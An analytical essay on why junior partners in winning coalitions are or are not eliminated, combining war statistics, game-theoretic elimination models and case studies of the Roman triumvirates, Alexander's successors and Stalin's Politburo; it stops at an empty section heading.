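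The cases Davis studied fit this rather well. France was still a major power after 1815 and Germany remained largely intact after 1918, and in both cases the main victors stayed at peace with each other for a long time. Denmark was no threat to anyone after 1864, and Germany and Japan were under occupation after 1945. In the Balkans, the Ottomans took advantage of the victors' quarrel to recapture the city of Edirne from Bulgaria, but the risk of this had not stopped Bulgaria from attacking.

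Twenty-six coalitions is a small sample for estimating how the effect of one condition depends on another. The victors also help decide how strong the loser will be. In 1815 they left France largely intact partly because they already wanted to cooperate, so some of the peace that followed may have come from that wish rather than from fear of France. Separating the two would require cases in which the loser's strength did not depend on the victors' choices.

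Partners who fear the loser also may not share the burden of containing it. Wolford, Landry and Galambos (2026), in *Collective Deterrence*, modelled a great power and its partners defending a settlement against a challenger, when none of them knows how bad a war would be for the others. When the great power has more to gain from fighting, the challenger is easier to deter, but the partners are more inclined to leave the work to the great power. This can suit a junior partner well, as it is protected while contributing little for as long as the great power cares about the settlement.

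### What the counts can tell us about junior partners

The failure rate of 12 in 26 is high partly because it counts a whole coalition as a failure if any two of its members fight, and larger coalitions contain many more pairs. Three members make three pairs, four make six, and ten make 45. If each pair had a 13.5 percent chance of fighting, independently of the others, then 35 percent of three-member coalitions and 58 percent of four-member coalitions would see at least one war between members.

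The 13.5 percent comes from Starr's *Coalitions and Future War* (1975) and is the share of 624 pairs of states that fought on the same side and later became enemies in a war. Among the pairs involved in a later war, 28.3 percent were on opposite sides, so former partners were much more likely to fight together again than against each other. Starr studied war partners in general, not just winners, so the two studies are not strictly comparable, but their results are closer than the headline figures suggest.

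Starr's figures are more useful for studying junior partners because they separate pairs by strength. Of the 624 pairs, 84 consisted of two major powers, and 36 percent of these, or about 30 pairs, became enemies. The overall rate implies that about 54 of the other 540 pairs, or 10 percent, also did. War between former partners was therefore over three times as common between two major powers as in pairs that included at least one weaker state. This supports the earlier suspicion that counts of such wars mostly reflect rivalry between great powers.

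We can't tell from 12 in 26 or 13.5 percent whether winning together makes war more likely without knowing how often similar states fought each other when they had not been allies. Most pairs of states never fight, but most are also far apart and have little to do with each other, so comparing former partners with all pairs would make the partners look unfairly dangerous. States that fight side by side are often neighbours or great powers, and such states have more wars with everyone.

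Starr compared war partners with former enemies and with pairs that had not both taken part in the war. Having been partners was the strongest influence he found, and former partners' relations were overwhelmingly peaceful. Whether two states were major powers and whether they shared a border were among the best predictors of which partnerships went bad. Starr found this gloomy because officials can do little about either. On this evidence, Riker's claim that victory itself turns allies against each other does not hold as a general rule, though it may describe what happens among a few strong victors.

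Wartime coalitions are usually unequal. In *Speaking with one voice*, Min (2022) measured how unevenly coalition members contributed to the fighting. The index is 1 if one member does everything and 1 divided by the number of members if all contribute the same, so equal partners score at most 0.5. The median coalition scored 0.66, which means at least half of these coalitions had a member that did clearly more than its share.

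Montenegro is an extreme example of how a count of wars between former allies can miss the fate of a weak coalition member. It fought on the winning side in the First World War, and Austria-Hungary occupied it in 1916. In November 1918, with Serbian troops in the country, an assembly deposed Montenegro's king and voted to unite with Serbia, its ally. Montenegro ceased to exist as a state, but a dataset of wars would not include the case because the two governments did not go to war.

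Researchers also commonly require at least 1,000 battle deaths before they call a conflict a war. The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, whose government in exile had been on the winning side in 1945, does not meet that threshold. The Soviet Union and several of its allies invaded to stop the country's political reforms, but the Czechoslovak army did not resist, and far fewer than 1,000 people died.

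## Why winners turn on each other in the next round

Most of the war partners in Starr's data stayed at peace with each other, although Riker expected victors to expel one of their own. One possible reason is that a victor invited to attack another partner fears being removed next. If the attack succeeds, fewer players remain, and the partner who proposed it may be strong enough to turn on the one who joined.

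Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled this worry in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006). Each player has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of the total can permanently eliminate everyone else. A group with more than half of the survivors' power can then do the same, and so on. Once nobody wants to eliminate anyone else, the remaining players share a fixed prize in proportion to their power. Players can't make binding promises to divide the prize differently or to stop eliminating people, and everyone looks ahead to the end of the game.

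### Strengths of 3, 4 and 5

If only two players are left, the stronger one has a majority and takes everything, so a pair can last only if its members are exactly equal in strength.

If three players have strengths of 3 (A), 4 (B) and 5 (C), any two can eliminate the third. A and B together have 7 against C's 5, and removing C would raise A's share of the prize from 25 to 43 percent. But B, the stronger of the two, would then eliminate A. A foresees this and refuses. A and B would each refuse to join C for the same reason. Every possible pair has a weaker member who would be eliminated next, so no pair forms and all three survive.

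Under Riker's theory, we would expect A and B to combine, since theirs is the smallest winning coalition. In his version they could settle the division with side payments, but here A can't rely on any division that B offers. This commitment problem keeps the peace, though people usually blame such problems for conflict. If B could bind itself to spare A, the two would remove C at once.

A fourth player, D, with a strength of 10, changes the result. D is stronger than any two of the others together, so it would eliminate its partners in any group of three. A, B and C have a combined strength of 12, which is enough to beat D, and they already know that their coalition would be stable afterwards. So they eliminate D, and A's share rises from 14 to 25 percent.

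So weak players sometimes survive, but being weak doesn't protect them. The table adds two more games, the last from a later paper on the same model.

| Strengths | Who goes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | Nobody | The weaker member of any pair would be next |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The 10 | The other three can beat it and are stable without it |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | The 2 | The 4 and the 7 can hold the 10 in check by themselves |
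| 3, 7, 11, 20 | Nobody | Without the 3, the 7 and the 11 could not hold off the 20 |

The weakest player is eliminated in the third game but survives in the fourth, because there the middle players need it against the strongest. They have 18 without it and 21 with it, against the strongest player's 20. A junior partner in that position is safe as long as the strongest player remains dangerous and the margin stays that narrow.

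A strong player may even gain by becoming weaker. Acemoglu and colleagues remark that people may want to give up their guns so that others will accept them as allies. In the second game, if D could permanently cut its strength from 10 to 4.5, A and B would prefer D to C as their third member, because a weaker partner takes a smaller share of the prize. D would get 39 percent instead of nothing. This works only if D can commit to not rearming later, and the model rules out promises of that kind.

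### Stability that one death can undo

Among players of nearly equal strength, the only groups of up to fifteen that are stable under majority rule are those with one, three, seven or fifteen members. Groups of four and five are unstable because three members make a majority and can trust each other. A group of six is also unstable, since its strongest three members have slightly more than half the total strength. A group of seven is stable because a majority takes at least four members, and groups of four, five and six are all unstable, so nobody risks forming one.

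If one of the seven dies of an illness, three of the remaining six lose everything, even though nobody's intentions have changed. I doubt real politicians count each other's strength this finely, but a group may plausibly have stayed at peace for years because of a balance that the loss of any member would destroy.

Tougher voting rules may not help the weak. Suppose that in the game of 3, 4 and 5 a group needs more than 60 percent of the remaining power to eliminate anyone. B and C have 75 percent, so they can remove A. C would then have only 56 percent of what is left, too little to remove B, so B no longer has a reason to refuse C's invitation.

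This reasoning assumes that people look ahead. A short-sighted A would accept B's offer and be eliminated next. Participants in *An experimental study of self-enforcing coalitions* played a version of the game for money, and over time their choices moved closer to those of farsighted players. This is only partly reassuring, because people in a laboratory can learn from being eliminated and try again.

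### Letting the weaker side win sometimes

In this model the larger side always wins. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, kept the rule against binding promises but made fighting uncertain. They had in mind struggles such as those in the Soviet Politburo after Lenin's death and the Second Roman Triumvirate. Three players share a prize worth 1 in proportion to their strength while they stay at peace. If a side of total strength a attacks a side of total strength d, the attackers win with probability

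a^α / (a^α + d^α)

and the losers get nothing. The exponent α measures how reliably strength decides a fight. A side twice as strong as its opponent wins 67 percent of the time if α is 1, 80 percent if α is 2 and more than 99 percent if α is 8. As α grows very large, the larger side becomes almost certain to win, as in the earlier model.

When α is above 1, the stronger of two survivors attacks because its chance of winning a fight is greater than the share of the prize it would get in peace. Anyone who joins a coalition therefore has to take two fights into account.

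Suppose three players have strengths of 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to its strength raised to the power α, with α equal to 2. If the weakest player joins the middle one against the strongest, they have 0.60 against 0.40 and win with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.692. The weakest then beats its former partner with probability 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.1225), or 0.338. Its chance of winning both fights is therefore 0.234, which is worth less than the 0.25 it has in peace, so it refuses the alliance.

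So far this matches the game of 3, 4 and 5, but now the middle player is willing to join the strongest. Together they beat the weakest 90 percent of the time. If they win, the middle player has a 43 percent chance of beating the strongest, so joining is worth 0.39 to it, compared with 0.35 in peace. The strongest gets 0.51 instead of 0.40. In the earlier model the middle player would have refused, because the strongest was certain to beat it afterward.

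When the players' strengths are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, the weakest player has a better chance in the second fight. Joining the middle player is worth 0.336 to it, compared with 0.30 in peace, so it joins even though it knows its partner will attack it afterwards. There is a 41 percent chance that the two will win together and the partner will then destroy it.

The table shows what the weakest player can expect in each case.

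| What happens | 0.25, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.33, 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays at peace | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| It joins the middle player against the strongest | 0.234 | 0.336 |
| It joins the strongest against the middle player | 0.218 | 0.319 |
| The other two attack it | 0.100 | 0.155 |
| The other two fight while it stays out | 0.306 | 0.421 |

### Refusing and staying out

The first column shows why the weakest player may be wrong to refuse. If it does, the middle player can join the strongest in attacking it, which leaves the weakest with 0.10. A weakest player that foresees this should accept the 0.234. The middle player also prefers this alliance, since attacking the strongest with the weakest is worth 0.46 to it, while attacking the weakest with the strongest is worth only 0.39. Polborn and Polborn assume that a player who turns down an offer expects lasting peace, but they acknowledge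 that the fear of a later attack can make a player accept such an offer. They prove that, if each player has at least one chance to start a conflict, specifying the order of moves can never make more distributions of power stable than their simpler approach does.

In the second column, any two players gain by attacking the third, and the model does not determine which pair will form. If all three pairs are equally likely, the weakest player can expect 0.27, less than the 0.30 it gets in peace, while the strongest can expect 0.40, up from 0.37. The weakest therefore gains by joining an attack if it can, but it would be better off if nobody could attack.

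The weakest player gets its best result in both columns when the two stronger players fight each other without it. They may eliminate each other's advantage at no risk to it, and it then has to win only once. Polborn and Polborn find that very weak players always stay out of a fight between the other two if they can.

They can't always do so safely. Suppose that α is 8 in the first example, so that the stronger side nearly always wins. The weakest player would now get only 0.06 from joining the middle player, much less than the 0.25 it has in peace. But the middle player can attack the strongest without the weakest's agreement. If the weakest stays out, the strongest will probably win and then destroy it, so staying out is worth only 0.03 to the weakest. It therefore joins the attack, and the middle player ends up with everything about 90 percent of the time.

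This seriously undermines the reassuring result about 3, 4 and 5, which relied on the weakest player being able to prevent a war by refusing to join it. Refusing protects nobody if somebody else can start the war anyway.

More predictable fighting thus makes weak players less willing to agree to an attack in advance, because they are more likely to lose the second fight, but easier to drag into an attack that somebody else has begun. In the second example, the weakest player would still agree to join the middle player at an α of 8, where joining yields 0.314, but not at 9, where it yields 0.295. When α is below 1, strength matters so little that the weakest player does best to attack both others itself. Polborn and Polborn conclude that few distributions of power are stable at any α, and practically none are when α is above 20.

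### When war is expensive

Neither model includes the losses that fighting causes. These losses can keep two survivors from attacking each other, but that can leave the third player worse off, as the 60 percent rule did.

Polborn and Polborn give an example with strengths of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50 and an α of 2.2. If battles destroy nothing, these three stay at peace. They then suppose that each battle destroys part of the prize and evenly matched battles destroy the most. A war between the two stronger players would now destroy about 38 percent of the prize, so neither wants one. But eliminating the weakest would destroy only about 3 percent, and the middle player lets the strongest do it because it no longer fears being next. The strongest can expect about 0.52 and the middle player about 0.44, so both gain.

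This may be the paper's most worrying result for a junior partner. The junior partner was safe while its stronger partners distrusted each other, but lost that safety when war between them became too expensive to fight.

Risk aversion sometimes has the opposite effect. In the second example, the weakest player gives up a guaranteed 0.30 for a one-in-three chance of winning everything, and faces ruin or death if they lose. Few people would take that bet unless they expected an attack anyway.

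The models also hold each player's strength constant, though a war can change it. In the first example, suppose the middle player expects to lose a fifth of its strength in defeating the strongest, while the weakest loses none. The weakest then has a 44 percent chance in the second fight, and joining is worth 0.31 to it instead of 0.234. The division of losses in the first war can therefore decide which partner survives the second. Victors may also seize resources that make them stronger, which could favour either partner.

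### Buying survival

In both models the losers are removed completely and cannot save themselves by giving up some of what they have. Those assumptions fit a junta whose members kill each other better than they fit states, which can give up a province and survive. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) asked whether self-interest alone could keep every state in existence when nobody enforces agreements. They concluded that it can in at least one abstract world.

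In their theory, a state is essential if it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition and inessential if it belongs to none. In a system with strengths of 9, 7, 5 and 1, any two of the three larger states have a majority, so the smallest is inessential. The others can eliminate it safely because none of them will ever need it.

An essential state that faces elimination can save itself by giving another state enough resources to hold exactly half of the total. The others can't defeat that state, because together they only match it. None of them will help it gain more, since it could then eliminate them all.

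This lets the weakest player survive in the game of 2, 4, 7 and 10. The total is 23, so the weakest can give 1.5 to the strongest, bringing it to half the total, 11.5, and keep 0.5, a quarter of what it had. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the other three eliminate it. The smallest state in the system of 9, 7, 5 and 1 can't save itself this way, because even if it gave the strongest everything, the strongest would have 10 and would need 11.

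Ordeshook, Niou and Rose, in *The Balance of Power* (1989), call a system stable when no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. They define resource stability as a condition in which the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies do better than others. A system can be stable without being resource stable, and a weak state may then survive only by giving up resources, much like the fourth player in Butterworth's game.

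The payment also has to leave the recipient with exactly half of the states' total strength, but states can't measure each other's strength that precisely. Even if they could, if the recipient's economy then grew slightly faster than the others', it would soon have more than half and could eliminate all the other states, including the one that had paid it.

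## The Roman triumvirates and the successors of Alexander

Twice in the first century BC, three men shared control of Rome, and both times two of them went to war after the third had dropped out. The first time, a foreign army had killed Crassus, and the second time, Lepidus had lost his power to one of his partners. A larger group of generals fought over Alexander the Great's empire after 323 BC. They changed sides for forty years and ended with several kingdoms instead of one ruler.

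### Pompey, Crassus and Caesar

"First Triumvirate" is a modern name, in use by 1834, for a private pact with no legal standing. Badian (1991), in *M. Lepidus and the Second Triumvirate*, contrasts that pact with the later triumvirate, an official triple dictatorship.

In 60 BC Pompey, Crassus and Caesar each wanted something that opponents in the Senate were blocking. Pompey, Rome's most successful general, needed land for his veterans and approval for the settlement he had imposed on the east. Crassus, who was immensely rich, wanted better terms for the businessmen who collected taxes in Asia. Caesar had the least money and prestige, but he was about to become consul, one of Rome's two chief magistrates, and could then put the others' demands into law. He did this in 59 BC and obtained a command in Gaul for himself.

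Pompey, Crassus and Caesar renewed their pact in 56 BC. Pompey then took command of Spain and Crassus of Syria, while Caesar kept Gaul. Crassus used Syria as a base to invade the Parthian Empire, which covered Iran and Mesopotamia. The Parthians destroyed his army and killed him in 53 BC. Neither partner had betrayed him, though he probably went to war partly to match their military reputations.

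Plutarch, the Greek biographer, wrote in his life of Caesar that Crassus had been waiting to take on the winner of a fight between Caesar and Pompey. If so, his death removed a good reason for the two to avoid one. How much difference this made is hard to tell. Caesar's daughter Julia, whose marriage to Pompey had tied the two men together, had died a year earlier, and the conquest of Gaul was making Caesar stronger. Pompey still supported a law in Caesar's favour in 52 BC, after Crassus's death. War came only in January 49 BC, when Caesar's opponents insisted that he give up his army while Pompey kept his. Caesar, who had begun as the junior partner, won. Pompey fled to Egypt, where the king's advisers had him killed.

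### Lepidus gives up his legions

After Caesar's murder in 44 BC, three of his followers took over the state. Antony had been Caesar's fellow consul, Octavian was his young heir, and Lepidus was a senior general whose soldiers had already gone over to Antony. According to Plutarch's *Antony*, Antony fully controlled Lepidus's camp but let him keep the title of commander.

Lepidus still did well at first. Hayne's *The Defeat of Lepidus in 36 B.C.* compares the provinces the three men received in 43 BC. Lepidus got southern Gaul and Spain, and Antony got the rest of Gaul. Octavian looked the weakest, with Africa, Sardinia and Sicily, which were either at war or under threat from an enemy fleet.

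Antony and Octavian then went east to fight Caesar's assassins, Brutus and Cassius, and left Lepidus to hold Italy. Weigel notes in *Augustus' Relations with the Aemilii Lepidi* that Lepidus gave them seven of his legions for the campaign. Antony and Octavian won at Philippi in 42 BC and divided Lepidus's provinces between themselves.

Appian's *Civil Wars*, a history from the second century AD, reports that Antony and Octavian accused Lepidus of dealing with Sextus Pompeius, Pompey's surviving son, who held Sicily. If Octavian found the charge false, Lepidus was to have other provinces. Badian thinks the charge may well have been invented. Cassius Dio's *Roman History* gives the simpler reason that Lepidus had no part in the victory. Lepidus had in fact contributed by lending the legions, but he lost his leverage when he gave them up.

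Cassius Dio adds that the two victors now treated what they had won together as "prizes to be won by rivalry with each other". Their agreement made Octavian responsible for curbing Lepidus if Lepidus turned hostile, and allowed them to give Lepidus Africa if he complained. Octavian sent him there in 40 BC and, according to Cassius Dio, wanted him to regard the province as a personal gift. Badian suspects that Octavian was keeping Lepidus available as a counterweight to Antony.

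Later that year Antony and Octavian came close to war at Brundisium. They settled by dividing the empire into eastern and western halves and leaving Africa to Lepidus. Lepidus was so marginal by 39 BC that Sextus, during peace talks that year, proposed replacing him as triumvir.

Antony and Octavian met again at Tarentum in 37 BC. Antony handed over 120 ships for the war against Sextus in return for a promise of 20,000 soldiers for his own war against Parthia. Appian says Octavian accused Antony of sending an agent to Lepidus to form an alliance against him. Octavia, Octavian's sister and Antony's wife, replied that the agent had gone to arrange a marriage between Antony's and Lepidus's children. The ancient accounts of the renewed triumvirate mention only Antony and Octavian, and Badian infers that the two men may have left Lepidus out altogether. However, an inscription from Lepidus's province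 calls him triumvir for the second time.

### Three days' work in Sicily

Octavian still needed Lepidus against Sextus. In 36 BC Lepidus landed in Sicily with twelve legions and took much of the west of the island, while Octavian lost one fleet to a storm and most of another in battle. Cassius Dio reports that when they joined forces, Octavian treated Lepidus as a lieutenant rather than a colleague.

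In September, Octavian's admiral Agrippa destroyed Sextus's fleet at Naulochus, and Sextus fled. Eight of Sextus's legions in Messana offered to surrender. Agrippa wanted to wait for Octavian, but Lepidus accepted at once, let the men plunder the city alongside his own troops, and added them to his army. He now had 22 legions, while Octavian had come to the island with 21. Lepidus claimed Sicily and offered to exchange it and Africa for the provinces he had lost after Philippi.

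Octavian refused and sent agents among Lepidus's soldiers. The men from Messana were the easiest to win over because, according to Appian, they feared that the terms Lepidus had given them would be worthless unless Octavian confirmed them. They doubted that Lepidus would hold power long enough to keep his promises. Octavian then rode into the camp with a small escort. Lepidus's guards drove him off, but over the following night whole units changed sides. When Lepidus clung to a standard to stop its bearer from leaving, the man threatened to kill him unless he let go.

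Hayne argues that Lepidus's gamble was reasonable and that he could have won. The argument is persuasive about his demands, which were roughly what his colleagues had promised him in 43 BC. It is less persuasive about his chances, because his legions were probably at about half strength and eight of them had changed sides a few days earlier. But the stories of his laziness and stupidity deserve some suspicion, because Octavian wrote up his speeches about his achievements and circulated them as pamphlets, giving later historians his version to work from.

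### Why Antony stayed out and Lepidus lived

Polborn and Polborn mention the episode as an example of a third player staying out of a fight between the other two. Antony had little choice, because he was besieging a city in Media, in north-western Iran, and the Parthians had just destroyed a large part of his army. By the time he could have intervened, Octavian had taken over Lepidus's troops and province.

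Antony also had little standing to object, because he had helped strip Lepidus of his provinces after Philippi. Octavian made the outcome easier to accept by replacing Antony's lost ships and giving him honours in Rome. Hayne says Antony did little more than protest at the time, while Weigel finds no surviving evidence of even an official protest in 36 BC.

Antony made the charge three years later, when he and Octavian were preparing for war. Cassius Dio reports that he demanded for himself half of the territory and troops that Octavian had taken from Lepidus and Sextus. According to Plutarch, Octavian replied that he would share his gains when Antony shared Armenia, which Antony had recently seized.

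Lepidus was removed from power but spared, because Octavian had little to gain by killing him. When Lepidus's own cavalry offered to kill him, Octavian refused. He sent Lepidus to Rome as a private citizen but let him remain *pontifex maximus*, Rome's chief priest. That office lasted for life, and Octavian declined to take it even when the people offered it to him. Weigel considers this shrewd, since breaking the rule would have made Octavian look bad for the sake of a title. Lepidus lived for another 24 years, under guard and occasionally humiliated in the Senate, but Octavian had Lepidus's son executed for plotting against him.

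The many slaves who had run away to join the armies during the civil wars fared worse after the victory in Sicily. Sextus had secured their freedom in his treaty with the triumvirs, but once he was gone, Octavian sent sealed orders to every army to arrest them on the same day. He returned them to their masters and had the unclaimed ones executed.

Octavian's own soldiers mutinied because they wanted the rewards he had promised. Cassius Dio says Octavian ignored them at first because he no longer had an enemy to face. The soldiers then threatened to leave, since they expected a war with Antony and thought Octavian would need them. He discharged about 20,000 men and gave the rest money and promises of more. A tribune called Ofilius told him that crowns were toys and that soldiers wanted land and cash, and disappeared the next day. The army kept some leverage after its victory because another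 war was coming.

Appian says that Antony and Octavian had long suspected they would fight once their other rivals were gone. Sextus fled to the east, where one of Antony's officers executed him in 35 BC. Octavian had offered to lay down his powers when Antony returned from Parthia, but neither man gave up his powers. Cassius Dio says they broke openly when no outside enemy was causing trouble. Octavian defeated Antony at sea off Actium in 31 BC, and Antony killed himself in Egypt the next year.

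### The wars over Alexander's empire

Alexander left a half-brother unfit to rule and an unborn son. His generals governed first as their deputies, then as kings. Because the earliest histories of these wars are lost, the fullest surviving account of the first two decades is by Diodorus of Sicily, who wrote more than two centuries later, as Landucci Gattinoni (2011) notes in *Diodorus 18. 39.1–7 and Antipatros's Settlement at Triparadeisos*.

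| Years BC | Target | Main allies against him | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 321–320 | Perdiccas | Antipater, Craterus, Antigonus, Ptolemy | His own officers killed him |
| 315–311 | Antigonus | Cassander, Lysimachus, Ptolemy, Seleucus | A peace that left him the strongest |
| 302–301 | Antigonus | The same four | He died in battle at Ipsus |
| 288–285 | Demetrius, his son | Lysimachus, Pyrrhus, Ptolemy, Seleucus | He lost Macedonia and surrendered |

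Perdiccas was the first regent, and the others combined against him when he seemed to be aiming for the throne. He invaded Ptolemy's Egypt but lost many men trying and failing to cross the Nile. Several of his officers, including Seleucus, then murdered him. The victors made Antipater, who ruled Macedonia, the new regent and gave Seleucus Babylonia. Seleucus had changed sides at the right moment and did much better than Craterus, who had died fighting for the coalition against Perdiccas.

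Antigonus took command of the war against Perdiccas's remaining supporters. He defeated the ablest of them, Eumenes, with help from Seleucus and from Peithon, the governor of Media. Eumenes's own soldiers handed him over, and Antigonus put him to death. Antigonus then executed Peithon and demanded that Seleucus account for the revenues of Babylonia, and Seleucus fled to Ptolemy. Of all these episodes, this one comes closest to the danger that the argument about victorious coalitions implies for junior partners. Antigonus no longer needed Peithon or Seleucus, and both were strong enough to cause him trouble.

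Seleucus persuaded Ptolemy, Lysimachus of Thrace and Cassander, who was Antipater's son and now ruled Macedonia, to act together. In Livius' translation, *Appian on the career of Seleucus*, they ask Antigonus to share his new territory and money, and he scorns the request. In 312 BC Ptolemy defeated Antigonus's son Demetrius at Gaza. He then lent Seleucus no more than 800 infantry and about 200 cavalry, according to Livius' *Diodorus on the outbreak of the Babylonian War*, and Seleucus retook Babylon with them.

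Seleucus's allies Cassander, Lysimachus and Ptolemy made peace with Antigonus in 311 BC. The terms Diodorus records give Antigonus authority over Asia and do not mention Seleucus. Seleucus had brought the allies together against Antigonus, and they left him to fight alone. He fought on for about two years and kept Babylonia.

### Dividing the spoils of Ipsus

Antigonus and Demetrius went on expanding, and in 306 BC they took the title of king. Their rivals soon did the same and renewed their alliance in 302 BC. Lysimachus and Seleucus did most of the fighting at Ipsus, in what is now western Turkey, and Seleucus brought several hundred Indian elephants. Antigonus died there, aged over eighty according to Appian's *Syrian Wars*.

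Lysimachus took western Anatolia, and Seleucus was to have Syria. Cassander's brother Pleistarchus received Cilicia, on the coast between them. Ptolemy had not come to the battle, but had used the war to occupy Coele-Syria, the southern part of Syria. The others assigned it to Seleucus, but Ptolemy refused to leave.

Diodorus has Seleucus say that, for the sake of their friendship, he will not fight Ptolemy over the territory for the moment. Livius' *The battle of Ipsus* suggests that Seleucus had run out of money. He may also have been grateful to Ptolemy, who had sheltered him and lent him troops, but the large army Ptolemy already had in the territory was probably reason enough not to fight. Their descendants fought six wars over it.

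The partners changed sides almost immediately. Lysimachus married Ptolemy's daughter, so Seleucus looked for an ally and chose Demetrius, who had lost most of his father's lands but still had a fleet. In about 299 BC Demetrius landed in Cilicia on his way to marry his daughter to Seleucus. Pleistarchus went to Seleucus to complain that he was making friends with the common enemy without consulting the other kings. According to Plutarch, while Pleistarchus was away Demetrius seized 1,200 talents from a treasury in Cilicia and then took the province.

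Seleucus had come to value Demetrius more than Pleistarchus, though he had not attacked Pleistarchus. A ruler whose position depended on an agreement among stronger kings had no other protection when they stopped caring about it. Seleucus did not get Cilicia at this point either, because Demetrius refused his offer to buy it.

Demetrius became king of Macedonia in 294 BC, a few years after Cassander's death, and soon began building a huge fleet and army. Lysimachus and Pyrrhus, the king of Epirus in north-western Greece, drove him out in 288 BC and divided Macedonia. Within about three years Lysimachus took Pyrrhus's half too. Demetrius became Seleucus's prisoner. Lysimachus offered a large sum to have him killed, but Seleucus kept him in comfort until he drank himself to death. Like Lepidus, he was harmless without an army, and he may have been useful as a threat to Lysimachus.

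Lysimachus now ruled Macedonia, Thrace and much of Anatolia, but he lost support within his kingdom when he had his eldest son, Agathocles, put to death. Many of Agathocles' supporters fled to Seleucus and urged him to invade. Seleucus defeated and killed Lysimachus at Corupedium in 281 BC, twenty years after they had jointly defeated Antigonus. The other two members of the alliance against Antigonus had already died of natural causes.

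### One ruler or several kingdoms

The historian Devereaux, writing about the balance of power in *Collections*, cites the successor kingdoms as states that kept aligning against whoever was strongest. Weaker states do this because they have more freedom while several powers compete. The coalitions against Perdiccas, Antigonus and Demetrius fit this pattern well, as does Seleucus's switch to Demetrius, who was weak at the time but had ships that could help against Lysimachus and Ptolemy.

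Such coalitions need a third party with an army, and Rome had none after 36 BC. Sextus was on the run, Lepidus was a private citizen, and the client kings of the east were too weak to decide a war between Antony and Octavian. The two men had settled their quarrels at Brundisium and Tarentum while Sextus still held Sicily, but they made no such settlement after his death. Among Alexander's generals there were nearly always at least three strong kings, so the loser of one war could find a partner for the next.

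Distance helped some of the weaker partners and harmed others. Seleucus could recover Babylon because Antigonus's main forces were far away. Antony was too far away to help Lepidus, even if he had wanted to. Lepidus had been safer in Africa, with the sea between him and Octavian, than on an island with Octavian's whole army. He fought hard in Sicily and lost his power within days of the victory. Ptolemy had stayed away from Ipsus and kept the land he had occupied, so the size of a partner's contribution did not reliably predict what he kept.

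A secure home territory seems to matter more, and Ptolemy had the best one in Egypt. He defeated invasions there by Perdiccas in 321 or 320 BC and by Antigonus in 306 BC. Yet Octavian took Egypt from Antony and Cleopatra in 30 BC with little fighting. The deserts and the Nile were the same, but Ptolemy had met his invaders with his forces intact, while Antony had lost most of his fleet and army at Actium and his remaining troops were deserting.

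The Romans' power bases were also less separate than they look on a map. Antony ruled the east but wanted recruits from Italy, which Octavian controlled even though their treaty allowed both to recruit there. Both held offices in a single state whose capital was in Octavian's half, and Octavian could have the Senate and people turn against Antony. Alexander's successors, by contrast, were kings from 306 BC, each with his own court and revenues. A king's son could inherit his kingdom, and none of the successors needed a vote in a rival's capital. This difference does not explain everything, because Macedonian soldiers changed masters about as readily as Roman ones did.

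Even so, the successor wars came close to producing a single ruler. After Corupedium, Seleucus controlled most of Alexander's empire apart from Egypt, and no coalition had formed to stop him. A few months later he crossed into Europe to claim Macedonia. Ptolemy Ceraunus, a disinherited son of the Egyptian king and a guest at Seleucus's court, stabbed him to death and took Macedonia.

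## Stalin's allies in the Politburo and the moderate partners of revolutions

Stalin defeated his partners through votes and appointments over about seven years, whereas armies settled most disputes between partners in Rome and among Alexander's successors. From June 1924 the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body, had seven full members: Stalin, Trotsky, Zinoviev, Kamenev, Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky. Of the other six, all but Trotsky helped Stalin bring down at least one colleague, and all six were dead by the end of 1940.

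### Three rounds in seven years

Trotsky had organised the Red Army and was commissar for war, and many people expected him to succeed Lenin. Zinoviev ran the party in Petrograd (Leningrad from 1924) and the Communist International, which directed foreign communist parties. Kamenev led the Moscow party. The Trotskyist writer Tony Cliff, in *Trotsky and the triumvirate*, dates their secret pact with Stalin to December 1922 or January 1923, when illness had ended Lenin's work in the Politburo. The three agreed to keep Trotsky from taking over.

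The conflict became public in the autumn of 1923, when Trotsky and his supporters attacked the leadership for stifling debate and demanded elected party committees. Stalin's allies did much to defeat them. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a Trotskyist publication, quotes the historian Barinov's judgment that Zinoviev made Petrograd the most implacable centre of the campaign against them. When Trotsky lost his post as war commissar in January 1925, Zinoviev and Kamenev wanted to remove him from the Politburo as well, but Stalin refused.

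By then the three were drifting apart. Cliff argues that Trotsky's defeat had weakened the bond between them and economic troubles then gave them something to quarrel about. After a drought in 1924, grain cost twice as much in August as it had a year earlier. Zinoviev and Kamenev came to share Trotsky's view that the state should industrialise faster and tax richer peasants more heavily. Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky wanted to keep the New Economic Policy (NEP), which let peasants sell their grain on the market, and Stalin sided with them. At the party congress of December 1925, Kamenev said openly that Stalin could not unite the leadership, and the delegates backed Stalin by 559 votes to 65.

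Trotsky stayed out of that fight. He joined Zinoviev and Kamenev in 1926, but he no longer led the army and they had lost control of the party in Leningrad and Moscow. The party expelled all three at the end of 1927. A few weeks later, Stalin responded to a grain shortage by sending officials to seize grain, and he soon turned against the NEP altogether. Bukharin's group resisted. In July 1928 Bukharin secretly visited Kamenev, who no longer had any votes to offer, and told him that Stalin would strangle them all.

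| Target | Stalin's main allies | Main offices lost | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trotsky | Zinoviev, Kamenev | War commissariat, January 1925; Politburo, October 1926 | Murder by a Soviet agent, August 1940 |
| Zinoviev | Bukharin, Rykov, Tomsky | Leningrad party, Politburo and Communist International, 1926 | Execution, August 1936 |
| Kamenev | Bukharin, Rykov, Tomsky | Full Politburo seat, January 1926 | Execution, August 1936 |
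| Bukharin | Molotov, Kaganovich and others | Editorship of *Pravda* and Politburo, 1929 | Execution, March 1938 |
| Tomsky | Molotov, Kaganovich and others | Trade unions, 1929; Politburo, July 1930 | Suicide, August 1936 |
| Rykov | Molotov, Kaganovich and others | Head of government and Politburo, December 1930 | Execution, March 1938 |

### What Stalin's allies thought they were doing

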